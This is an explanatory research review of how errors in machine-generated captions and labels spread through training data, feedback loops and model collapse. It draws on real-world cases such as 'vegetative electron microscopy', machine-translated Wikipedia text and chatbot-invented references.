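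The evidence doesn't support the word "amplify". The ImageNet column compares the models with corrected labels, so it counts only the models' mistakes. The other column compares them with uncorrected labels, so it counts the models' mistakes and the label errors together. A new test set with exactly as many wrong labels as the original ImageNet would still have a ratio above 1. To find out whether errors had become more common, researchers would have to compare the two sets of uncorrected labels.

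The estimate also assumes that the two models make the same mistakes equally often on both kinds of pictures. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the highest ratio, because its makers chose pictures that a model had failed on. It is also doubtful for sketches and toys, which are harder to recognise than photographs. ImageNet-V2 is the fairest comparison because its makers imitated the original method.

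All six sets inherited ImageNet's overlapping and badly defined categories, and sometimes its way of collecting pictures. For example, ImageNet's "tiger cat" category includes striped house cats, small wild cats and tigers, and a new dataset that uses this category could easily repeat the confusion with different pictures. The six sets didn't copy ImageNet's wrong labels, because their pictures are newly collected. Test sets that reuse the original pictures and labels, such as ImageNet-C, inherit the errors directly.

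ImageNet's labels came from web searches and crowd workers, not from a captioning model. The six derived sets are used mainly for testing, so their errors affect which model people consider best more than what a model learns.

### What happens when captions contain known errors?

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled the error rate by having GPT-4o replace some of the correct answers in 100,000 training examples with wrong ones. Most of the examples were questions and answers about pictures, and a wrong answer might say that a picture of three giraffes showed two. When 60 percent of the answers were wrong, the trained model's average score on 11 tests fell from 61.7 to 39.1. A model trained on only 40,000 correct examples scored 59.3, so the wrong answers did harm beyond reducing the number of correct ones.

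If 60 percent of the labels for yes-or-no questions are wrong, a model that learned them perfectly would usually answer wrongly. For questions with many possible answers, the correct answer could still be the most common label at the same error rate.

The damage was fairly shallow. When Gou and colleagues switched off the 1.4 percent of parameters most closely tied to the wrong answers, the score recovered to 57.1. When they left one type of question uncorrupted, the model still did well on that type even though most of the answers in its training data were wrong. It seems to have learned to answer certain kinds of question wrongly while still recognising what was in the picture. But GPT-4o had produced these errors deliberately. A captioning model's unintentional errors may look more like its correct captions, which could make them harder to separate and undo.

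In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent (2025) studied ordinary captioning mistakes. They trained the same model on 20 million image-text pairs from each of four sources. One source was web alt-text, and the other three were machine captions of varying quality. GPT-4o split each caption into details and checked them, and a caption counted as error-free only if every detail was right.

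| Training text | Error-free training captions | Error-free captions by the trained model | The same after further training | Average score on 14 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text from the web | – | 68.4% | 39.3% | 52.1 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B, an older set of machine captions | 29.7% | 33.8% | 43.6% | 53.4 |
| Captions by Qwen2-VL, an open model | 48.3% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 57.8 |
| Tencent's improved captions | 77.9% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 58.3 |

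The published average includes the error-free rate as a fifteenth test. The last column excludes it to separate general ability from caption accuracy. The scores in that column are from before the further training.

The models trained on the worst and the best captions each scored within about four points of their training captions. The worst set had different pictures from the others, which weakens the comparison, but the test pictures came from the same collection as that set, which should have helped the model trained on it. The 48.3 percent for Qwen2-VL is less comparable because Zhang and colleagues measured it on another set of pictures. GPT-4o may also have judged Tencent's captions leniently, since it wrote the first drafts of the examples used to train Tencent's captioner.

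*Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) takes the more direct approach of fixing errors before training. Its method checks which objects are in a machine-generated picture and rewrites captions that don't match. In the paper's examples, a model trained on the repaired captions names objects and describes their details and relations more accurately than two earlier captioning systems. This fits the Tencent result, although selected examples are weaker evidence than an error rate.

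### How can faulty captions improve a model?

Training on uncorrected Qwen2-VL captions instead of alt-text raised the average score on the 14 other tests from 52.1 to 57.8. The older machine captions also gave a slightly higher average than alt-text, even though 70 percent of them contained an error.

This is possible because a caption with a mistake can still be mostly right. In the older set, three quarters of the details were correct. A model still learns something about dogs and windows from a caption that describes a brown dog, a sofa and a window but gets the sofa's colour wrong. Alt-text often describes little of the picture or doesn't match it at all, so it is fairer to compare faulty machine captions with faulty alt-text than with perfect captions.

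At first, the model trained on alt-text wrote a slightly larger share of error-free captions than the one trained on Qwen2-VL's captions. It lost this advantage when all the models received the same light further training, and its share fell to 39.3 percent. A likely reason is that its earlier captions were short and so had few chances for mistakes, and it then learned to write longer ones.

Training on machine captions helped with some subjects and hurt with others. On 1,197 pictures, the model trained on Qwen2-VL's captions was much better than the alt-text model at identifying clothing (50 against 30 percent), but worse on animals (54 against 61) and plants (32 against 38). People who post a picture of a rare orchid often give its name, while a captioning model may just write "a purple flower". Tencent's captioner takes names from the alt-text, and the model trained on its captions did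 better than the alt-text model on plants and about as well on animals.

How a model uses captions can also reduce the effect of random mistakes. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a search model trained entirely on machine-written descriptions. During training, software condensed each description into a single list of numbers, so one wrong word had less influence than it would if the model had to reproduce the text. The model was good at finding scanned documents, even though their descriptions were generated without a human caption to work from. But the paper warns that repeated errors, omissions and biases can still pass into the model, and it didn't measure how many do.

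Captioning models make systematic errors that later models could learn. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) notes that different models tend to invent different kinds of detail. In one example, a model added that some envelopes were probably for mailing, apparently because envelopes and mailing often occur together in text. A later model trained on many such captions would have no signal that the addition is a mistake.

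Training on more detailed captions can make a model's errors and bias worse. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) compared short COCO captions with longer machine-written ones for the same pictures. The longer captions contained more invented details and more gender bias. For instance, the COCO captions showed almost no gender bias in mentioning handbags, while one set of machine captions was strongly biased towards men. Models trained on the longer captions showed more of both problems than a model trained on the short ones.

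An average score can hide harm to a particular task. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on captions Meta generated for its social-media videos made a model much better at matching videos with text but worse at classifying videos. The researchers suspected that the cause was repetitive wording, which they found in about 3 percent of the captions, and had a language model rewrite the captions in more varied language.

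## Do errors grow when each model labels data for the next?

Errors can grow, but the amount varies widely. In the main experiments on this question, a bias in the labels grew by between less than one percentage point and nearly the maximum possible. It grew least when each model used its labels in about the same proportions as the data it had learned from. New human labels in every round also help limit this growth.

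### A model of the feedback loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a dataset that people and models build together. On a photo site, for example, some users tag their own pictures and others accept automatic tags. The first model learns only from human labels. In each later round, people label m new items and the latest model labels another k. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on all the data collected so far.

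The researchers track one statistic at a time, such as the share of hospital photos labeled "nurse". They define amplification as the increase in this share from the original human labels to a model's labels.

The result depends on the calibration error, d, which is the gap between the share in a model's training labels and the share in the labels it then writes. If 60 percent of the training labels are "nurse" and the trained model labels 63 percent of similar photos "nurse", d is 3 points. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however many rounds there are, the average amplification is never more than:

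((m + k)/m) × d

The limit is twice d if models write half of the new labels, and five times d if they write 80 percent. With a calibration error d of 3 points, the bias could grow by at most 6 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

There is a limit because new human labels keep pulling the dataset back. Suppose the dataset has drifted b points away from the human share. A model trained on it can add at most d, so its labels are off by at most b + d, while the new human labels are off by zero on average. The dataset stops drifting when the new items, taken together, are no further off than the old ones:

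b = k(b + d)/(m + k), which gives b = (k/m) × d

A model trained on this dataset can drift by another d, for a total of up to ((m + k)/m) × d. In the example with 80 percent machine labels, the dataset drifts by at most 12 points and the model's labels by at most 15. If people stop labelling, m is zero and there is no limit on the drift.

The proof assumes that the calibration error doesn't grow as the dataset does, and that people keep labelling the same kinds of items in the same way. It also treats human labels as correct, so mistakes that people make consistently don't count as amplification. Individual labels can be wrong even when the calibration error is low, because a model could label the correct share of photos "nurse" but apply the label to the wrong photos.

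### Why choosing the likeliest label amplifies bias

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women who work in health care, where nothing in the picture shows whether the woman is a nurse or a doctor. Twice as many of the women are nurses as doctors, so a model that always chooses the most likely label will call all of them nurses.

Suppose a dataset starts with photos of 200 women who are nurses and 100 who are doctors. A model trained on it then labels 300 new photos with the same mix of women, and it labels all of them "nurse". The share of "nurse" labels rises from 67 to 83 percent, although the real share of nurses hasn't changed. The next model, trained on all 600 photos, will be even more confident that women in such photos are nurses.

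A model can instead sample each label at random according to the probabilities it has learned. It would then label about two thirds of the women as nurses and one third as doctors, and the dataset would keep its proportions.

Sampling makes more individual mistakes, however. In this example, a sampled label is right 56 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), while always answering "nurse" is right 67 percent of the time. The likeliest label is better for someone looking up a single photo, but a later model learns the true proportions only from sampled labels. An archive could serve both uses by storing the likeliest label with its probability.

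Choosing the most likely label also removes random errors if the right label is still the most common, while sampling reproduces them. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes the same tension in training models repeatedly on their own predictions, which has a long record of success but can also make a model forget the original data.

Some image classifiers behave like samplers even though they choose the most likely label for each picture. If a network is trained until it fits every example, even the unusual ones, its mistakes on difficult pictures tend to follow the proportions in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto use this idea to explain why some loops are stable, but it is a conjecture, and nobody had shown that it holds for language models.

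### What happened in the experiments

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a collection of small synthetic pictures in ten categories. Half of the pictures showed dogs, and Taori and Hashimoto tracked the share that each model labelled "dog". They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share rose by 0.8 points when models produced 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they produced half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

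Both increases were well below the theoretical limit. The limit assumes that the calibration error stays the same, but the error probably shrank as the dataset grew. When the researchers trained each model on only 50,000 pictures drawn at random from the dataset, the bias grew more and came closer to the limit. The bias fell over time in two variations with half machine labels, one that started with a smaller dataset and one that used a model with less training.

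In this experiment, another classifier supplied the labels that stood in for human ones. A version with real images gave similar results, though over fewer rounds.

The second experiment was much less stable. It used imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with what is happening and who is taking part. The researchers looked at activities, such as cooking, for which the human labels were mostly female. Of those human labels, 70 percent were female, but the first model labelled 90 percent of the photos female, before any feedback. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 97 percent when models wrote 80 percent of the new labels and 95 percent when they wrote half.

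Most of the increase therefore came from training a single model on human labels. The loop added only 5 to 7 points, partly because there was little room left for an increase. The calibration error of 20 points also made the theoretical limit useless by pushing it above 100 percent. Adding five times that error to the original 70 percent gives 170 percent, and even adding twice the error gives 110 percent.

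In activities with mostly male labels, the female share fell instead. Where people had labelled 20 to 40 percent of the photos female, the models labelled less than 10 percent female. An overall count of men and women could hide both changes because they partly cancel out.

In the third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences from the web. This task is closer to captioning because the model writes free text in response to something real. The researchers compared two ways of choosing words. Beam search looks for the most probable text as a whole, while nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the more probable ones. In each of 13 rounds, models wrote 80 percent of the new completions.

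The researchers counted quotation marks because repetitive completions often contained many of them. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The increase with beam search was larger than the theoretical limit, which the researchers had calculated from the first model's calibration error. Later models weren't guaranteed to stay within that error, and with beam search they apparently exceeded it.

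Amplification can also lower a statistic. A classifier rated 23 percent of the original texts as toxic, but only 14.5 percent of the first models' output. After 13 rounds, this figure was still 14.5 percent with sampling but had dropped to 11.5 percent with beam search. The models using beam search had therefore moved further from the data they were supposed to imitate, although less toxic text may be welcome.

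Taori and Hashimoto largely stopped the repetition by training the model five times as long, until it nearly memorised its data. With beam search, the last model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion. But it was far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) came straight from the training data, compared with 11 percent before.

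These models are small and now old, and there is little direct evidence about loops between recent large ones. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biases already compound from one generation of language models to the next. Their commentary includes no new experiment, but cites studies in which newer models are more biased than older ones. Newer models also differ in size and training method, so these comparisons can't establish that feedback is the cause.

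### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

Taori and Hashimoto kept every human label, but in much of the research on "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they learn from earlier models' output, that output replaces the original data.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on a standard text collection and had it write a continuation of each passage. The next model learned only from these continuations, and so on for nine generations. The later models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity on the original kind of text, a measure of prediction error, was 20 to 28 points higher than the first model's 34. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original text, the losses were minor. But those models trained for twice as many passes through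 the data, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

Rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one record in 1,000 is about a particular subject, and each model learns from 1,000 records drawn from the previous model's output. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that those 1,000 records include none on that subject. In the simplest version of this loop, later models can then never recover it. This matters for library catalogues because many of their subject terms are rare.

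Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write new stories to train the next. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Training on a larger set of stories from only the latest model still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the old stories didn't come from dataset size alone.

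A model that generates molecule shapes gave similar results. But the error of a model that generates faces still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

The mathematical part of the paper is especially relevant to annotation, because the items stay the same and only the labels are new. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an item's features. Each model's predictions, plus some random noise, become a new set of labels for the same items. After n models, the expected squared error is:

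if the data are replaced: first model's error × n

if they accumulate: first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth set of labels makes up only a tenth of the dataset when it is added, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

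This protection works because the noise is random. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't consider systematic errors, but their formula for the model's parameters implies that if every set of labels were off by the same amount in the same direction, the shifts would add up even with accumulation. Their sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but has no upper limit. The table compares the two cases, with the first model's error set to 1. It gives the squared error for random noise and the size of the error itself for a repeated mistake.

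| Models trained | Random noise, data replaced | Random noise, data accumulated | Repeated mistake, data replaced | Repeated mistake, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 100 | 5.2 |

Keeping the old labels therefore slows the growth of a systematic error but doesn't stop it. This agrees with Taori and Hashimoto's result, where the limit disappears if people add no new labels, even though the dataset still contains all the original ones.

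### Why researchers disagree about collapse

The two 2024 studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues found the worst losses when they discarded the original text, and much smaller losses when they kept a tenth of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that discarding the original text does harm.

The studies also used different methods to generate text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found to be less stable than sampling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues always sampled with some randomness and left the case of always choosing the most likely output to future work. Accumulation may protect less well in that case, which would affect any archive that stores only the most likely label.

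Researchers also mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one case, two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. The doubling would matter for an archive under either definition.

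Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their earlier data. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result for mixed data. It shows mathematically that synthetic data generally keep making a model worse unless their share of the dataset shrinks towards zero, and that the harm can be greater for larger models. The paper's comparison is with an equally large dataset of only real data. A model's error can stay within a limit, as in the accumulation study, and still be higher than it would be with real data alone. Few archives could afford human labels for every item, so a comparison with a smaller, human-labelled dataset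 is often more useful to them.

In 2025 and 2026 the question shifted from whether collapse is inevitable to how much real data is needed to prevent it. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) describes two 2026 studies in which mixing true and model-made labels at a fixed weight prevents deterioration. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that a high enough proportion of real data is critical, but warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. There is no agreed safe proportion, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the effects of mixing real and generated data have ranged from significant harm to some benefit, depending on the setting.

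### Do real items keep the labels accurate?

Most experiments on model collapse involve generated content, such as stories or faces. If a model stops generating faces with glasses and its output replaces the real photographs, the next model has no examples of glasses to learn from. But labeling a real photograph leaves the photograph itself unchanged. Even if ten models in a row label a water tower as a lighthouse, a person can still look at the photograph and see the error. The danger to an archive of real photographs or books is therefore probably smaller than these experiments suggest.

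Captions fall in between because the picture is real but a model writes the wording. That wording can become more repetitive with each round, like the completions full of quotation marks.

However, labels can go wrong even when the items are real. The imSitu photographs were real, and the models still came to label nearly everyone in some activities as female. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes another way this can happen. Zhang and Chen study screening, a step in which software picks the most useful features before it trains the final model. One of their datasets has only 71 samples but measures the activity of 4,088 genes, so the software has to discard most of them.

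The gene measurements were real throughout, but each generation's labels came from the previous model. Over the generations, the genes the software chose differed more and more from those it chose with the true labels. Even a final model trained on the true labels did worse, because some useful genes were no longer available to it.

In the simplest mathematical version of this process, each model learns only from the previous model's labels, and the features are unrelated to one another. The average signal is then multiplied each round by the ratio of labelled examples to features. With half as many examples as features, less than a thousandth of the signal remains after ten rounds. Eventually the models label no better than chance. The theory requires more features than examples, so it applies more to genetics than to a dataset of millions of photographs.

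Keeping some real labels helps but may not be enough. If 10 percent of the labels are always real, about a tenth of the original gap between useful and useless features remains on average, which may be too small to detect in a small sample. Accumulating the data works only if the useful features still rank highest in the combined labels. Otherwise, more data with the same distortion won't help.

### Does checking the labels between rounds help?

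A check can help a great deal if it targets the mistakes that the labelling method makes. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model that could add numbers of three to seven digits learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits from labels it had largely produced itself. To label a long sum, the researchers split it into short blocks, had the model add each block, and joined the answers.

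For 1133 + 2244, the blocks give 33 and 77, and the joined answer, 3377, is correct. For 1160 + 2245, they give 33 and 105, and the joined answer is 33105 instead of 3405. The method fails whenever a digit has to carry from one block to the next, so the researchers tried a filter that removed all such sums:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first round | 61% | 0.1–2.4% in all rounds |
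| Wrong labels, last round | 84% | 0.1–2.4% in all rounds |
| Final accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits | 33.5% | 93.7% |

Filtering only required knowing where the method fails, not what the correct answers were. The model even learned to solve the kind of sums the filter had removed, probably because it had seen carrying within the blocks.

Superficial checks helped much less. When the model labelled whole sums directly, a filter discarded suspiciously short answers but couldn't catch wrong answers of the right length. After 16 rounds, the model had advanced only to nine digits.

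In another task, a model wrote chains of computer commands, and a filter checked only whether their form was valid. The filter rejected none of the 42,556 labels, although about 9 percent were wrong in the first round and 30 percent in the third, when the chains were longer. The model still improved a great deal, getting 83 to 94 percent of test chains right, depending on their length.

The first model's accuracy also strongly affected later errors. In a third task, Shin and colleagues built routes through many rooms from the model's routes through single rooms. They compared a starting model that got about 99.4 percent of single rooms right with one that got about 79.9 percent right. The error rates in their labels for 13-room routes were 4.7 and 77.1 percent. After 12 rounds, average accuracy on routes of 2 to 13 rooms was 80.9 percent with the better starting model and 19.4 percent with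 the weaker one. Much of this growth in errors comes from the task, since one wrong room makes the whole route wrong.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, a linear regression model can improve by learning from its own checked predictions, without any new real labels. The paper also cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

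Captions are harder to check than sums because there is no simple rule that software can use to find the ones likely to be wrong. A second model can help, but any systematic errors it shares with the first will stay in the data, and those are the errors that accumulate.

Filtering can also leave gaps in the training data. Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, again by joining the answers for shorter strings. Their filter removed nearly all the wrong labels, but it also left no examples of runs longer than those in the original training data. The final model was right 97.6 percent of the time overall, although it almost always failed when joining two strings created a run at least three symbols longer than any in the separate parts. An archive that discards every doubtful caption could likewise lose most of its examples of unusual objects,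 with little change in its average accuracy.

The risk is greater when the checker relies on little data. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a perfect checker could keep repeated training stable, but variety steadily declines when organisations select synthetic data using only their own small collections. For example, a county archive that selected new captions for their resemblance to existing ones might keep captions of barns and railway stations but discard its only correct caption of a grain elevator.

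## Where has the whole cycle been seen outside the laboratory?

Nobody seems to have followed a single machine error all the way round, from an archive into a later model and then into new records. Four cases each document part of the cycle:

| Case | Error enters an archive | Later model trains on it | Later model repeats it | Repeated error enters new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" | Well supported | Inferred | Shown | Inferred |
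| Machine translation in small languages | Shown | Shown for Yiddish | Inferred | Not traced |
| References invented by chatbots | Shown, but the chatbot's role is inferred | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Species names suggested by an app | Shown, but people make some of the errors | Almost certain | Not measured | Not measured |

Some of these errors are in running text rather than annotations, but they get into archives and training data much as a wrong caption does.

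### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, but vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for the phrase and found it in more papers, most of them with authors from Iran.

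Magazinov also found a possible origin in a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them into "vegetative electron microscopy". A Google search for the phrase brings up this article, which suggests that its digitised text contains the mistake.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes the same fault in two scanned papers from the 1950s and adds a second origin for the phrase. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in the English captions or abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. A translation slip would explain both cases without any scanning error. The phrase in these two papers can't have come from OpenAI's GPT-3, the earliest model found to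 produce it, because GPT-3 came out in 2020.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers had them continue snippets of the 1950s papers. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. The newer models that have since replaced both may also have learned from articles that explain the mistake.

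The test is weaker evidence of where the models learned the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had disclosed using Common Crawl for GPT-3.

A model can also complete a text that wasn't in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes many cases in which models did this after being retrained from scratch without the texts. A nonsense phrase is harder to predict than an ordinary sentence, so the phrase was probably somewhere in GPT-3's training data. But it could have come from the Iranian papers and not the scans. The prompts came from the scanned papers, which makes the scans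 a somewhat more likely source.

The last link, from the models to new papers, is the least certain. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, and it had become more common in the 2020s. Researchers may have copied it from chatbots, or more of them may have made the same translation mistake. The test prompts came from old papers on bacteria, so it is unclear how often a model would produce the phrase for someone writing about wastewater. The authors Retraction Watch contacted didn't reply, and neither investigation connects a particular paper to a particular model.

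Publishers responded differently to the phrase. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing several concerns, and MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a third paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction.

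### Machine translation in small languages

The link from an archive to a model is clearest for Yiddish. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a public dataset of web pages created to train the language model mT5. They looked for web addresses that suggested a page was one of many automatic translations of a site, ran a second language-identification program, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

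Of about 144,000 pages, 42.2 percent came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8 percent appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9 percent were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. Software had labeled the Hebrew pages "Yiddish", which is a machine-generated annotation error in the strict sense.

mT5 was trained on mC4, so we know that a model learned from such pages, though Katz and colleagues analysed another group's reconstruction of the dataset and the exact pages may differ slightly. It is less clear how these pages affected mT5's Yiddish. General-purpose multilingual models often write Yiddish that is too close to German and reads like a translation, and a model that Katz and colleagues trained on carefully chosen Yiddish texts wrote more naturally. But they compared it with models such as Llama 3.1, not mT5, and a shortage of good Yiddish text could cause the same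 unnatural writing as an excess of bad translations.

Other small languages probably have similar problems. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and matched each one with its translations. Translations of sentences available in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than translations of those available in only two. Many of the widely translated sentences seemed to come from low-quality English articles, probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

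In the ten languages with the least text, each translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had written a large fraction of the web in smaller languages. They inferred this from counts of translated sentences and couldn't observe who or what had translated them. They also lacked the total number of sentences for the 36 smallest languages. The web pages date from 2017 to early 2020, before chatbots became popular.

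Wikipedia is especially important for small languages because many of them have few other public texts. It also affects which web pages end up in training data, since one widely used program for sorting Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied common web-text filters to every edition except English. The filters removed 29 percent of the articles, nearly all because they were close copies of others. They cite an earlier estimate that bots wrote 99 percent of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and 68 percent of those in Swedish.

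Bots often fill in a template with facts from a database, so their articles can be correct but very repetitive. To see whether this text was harmful, Tatariya and colleagues trained small models for 50 languages, once on the full Wikipedia and once on the filtered version. Most scores on a topic-recognition test differed by less than 5 points between the two versions. Filtering improved the Cebuano model by 12 points but lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by 12. Acehnese had only about 13,000 articles, and the filters had removed more than half of them. When the researchers instead adapted an existing multilingual model, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 8 points. Repetitive text can therefore be better than none if a model has little else to learn from. The test didn't measure whether models repeat translation mistakes.

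Translation tools are also common on some Wikipedia editions. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports that 44 of 106 Swahili articles were made with Wikipedia's translation tool or mainly by accounts that looked like bots. The articles covered selected topics, so the share for the whole edition may differ. The figure also isn't an error rate, because people can correct a translation before publishing it.

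In September 2025 Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. According to the decision quoted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic speakers had contributed in two decades, and machine translators had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. A single administrator had been deleting this nonsense.

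Larger Wikipedia editions have problems too. By March 2026, editors had restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. Some translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) points out that an AI-written article in one language can spread to others through translation. It also shows how hard such articles are to identify. In the Italian edition, one detector flagged 57 articles that a contributor had noted translating from French, but a second detector did not flag them.

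These cases don't show a complete loop. The Greenlandic translation tools may have learned from earlier nonsense on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but the committee didn't address this in its decision. To confirm a complete loop, someone would have to find a mistake in an old article, show that a translation model had learned it, and then find the same mistake in a newer article.

### References that chatbots invent

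A chatbot can invent a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, often with real researchers as its authors. In an example from Nature (2026), Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who develops software for finding faulty papers, came across a reference to his own work with a title like that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, though he had never published the paper there, and its identification number didn't lead to the preprint.

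Invented references are rare but have quickly become more common. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000.

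The problem seems to be worse in computer science. Briefly's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* quotes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences. The share of papers with at least one reference that a chatbot might have invented rose from about 0.3 percent in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twelve times that year's biomedical rate. Computer scientists may use chatbots more, but the studies also used different methods. Topaz's team tried to exclude real references with formatting problems, while the conference figure includes references that were only possibly invented.

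The audits show that invented references have entered the scientific record. Chatbots probably wrote most of them, but this is an inference from timing. The rate rose most sharply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. People can invent references too, but they are unlikely to have suddenly started doing so ten times as often.

The Decoder reports that when Topaz's team checked, publishers had not responded in 98.4 percent of the papers with invented references. Many of the papers were recent, so some publishers may not have had time. Review articles had a 57 percent higher rate of invented references than other papers, which is worrying because medical guidelines often rely on reviews.

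Researchers who copy references from a review could spread one that a chatbot invented, just as physicists spread misprinted page numbers. But the audits' published counts don't show how often this happens. Copying would also be harder to prove than with misprints, because two people who ask the same chatbot a similar question might get the same invented paper without either copying from the other.

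Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that invented references disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars, according to an abstract quoted by the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2026). A later model trained on reference lists containing them could learn this bias without repeating any particular invented paper. Whether this has happened is unknown.

### Species names suggested by an app

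iNaturalist, a website and app for recording plants and animals, is built around a feedback loop. A user uploads a photograph, and an image-recognition model suggests a species. The user can accept the suggestion or choose another name, and other users then agree or disagree. Once enough of them agree, the record can become "Research Grade", and iNaturalist shares many such records with GBIF, a global biodiversity database. The community's photographs and names are also the training data for the next model. In January 2026, iNaturalist (2026) announced a model that covered more than 110,000 species and other groups, up from 55,000 in 2022.

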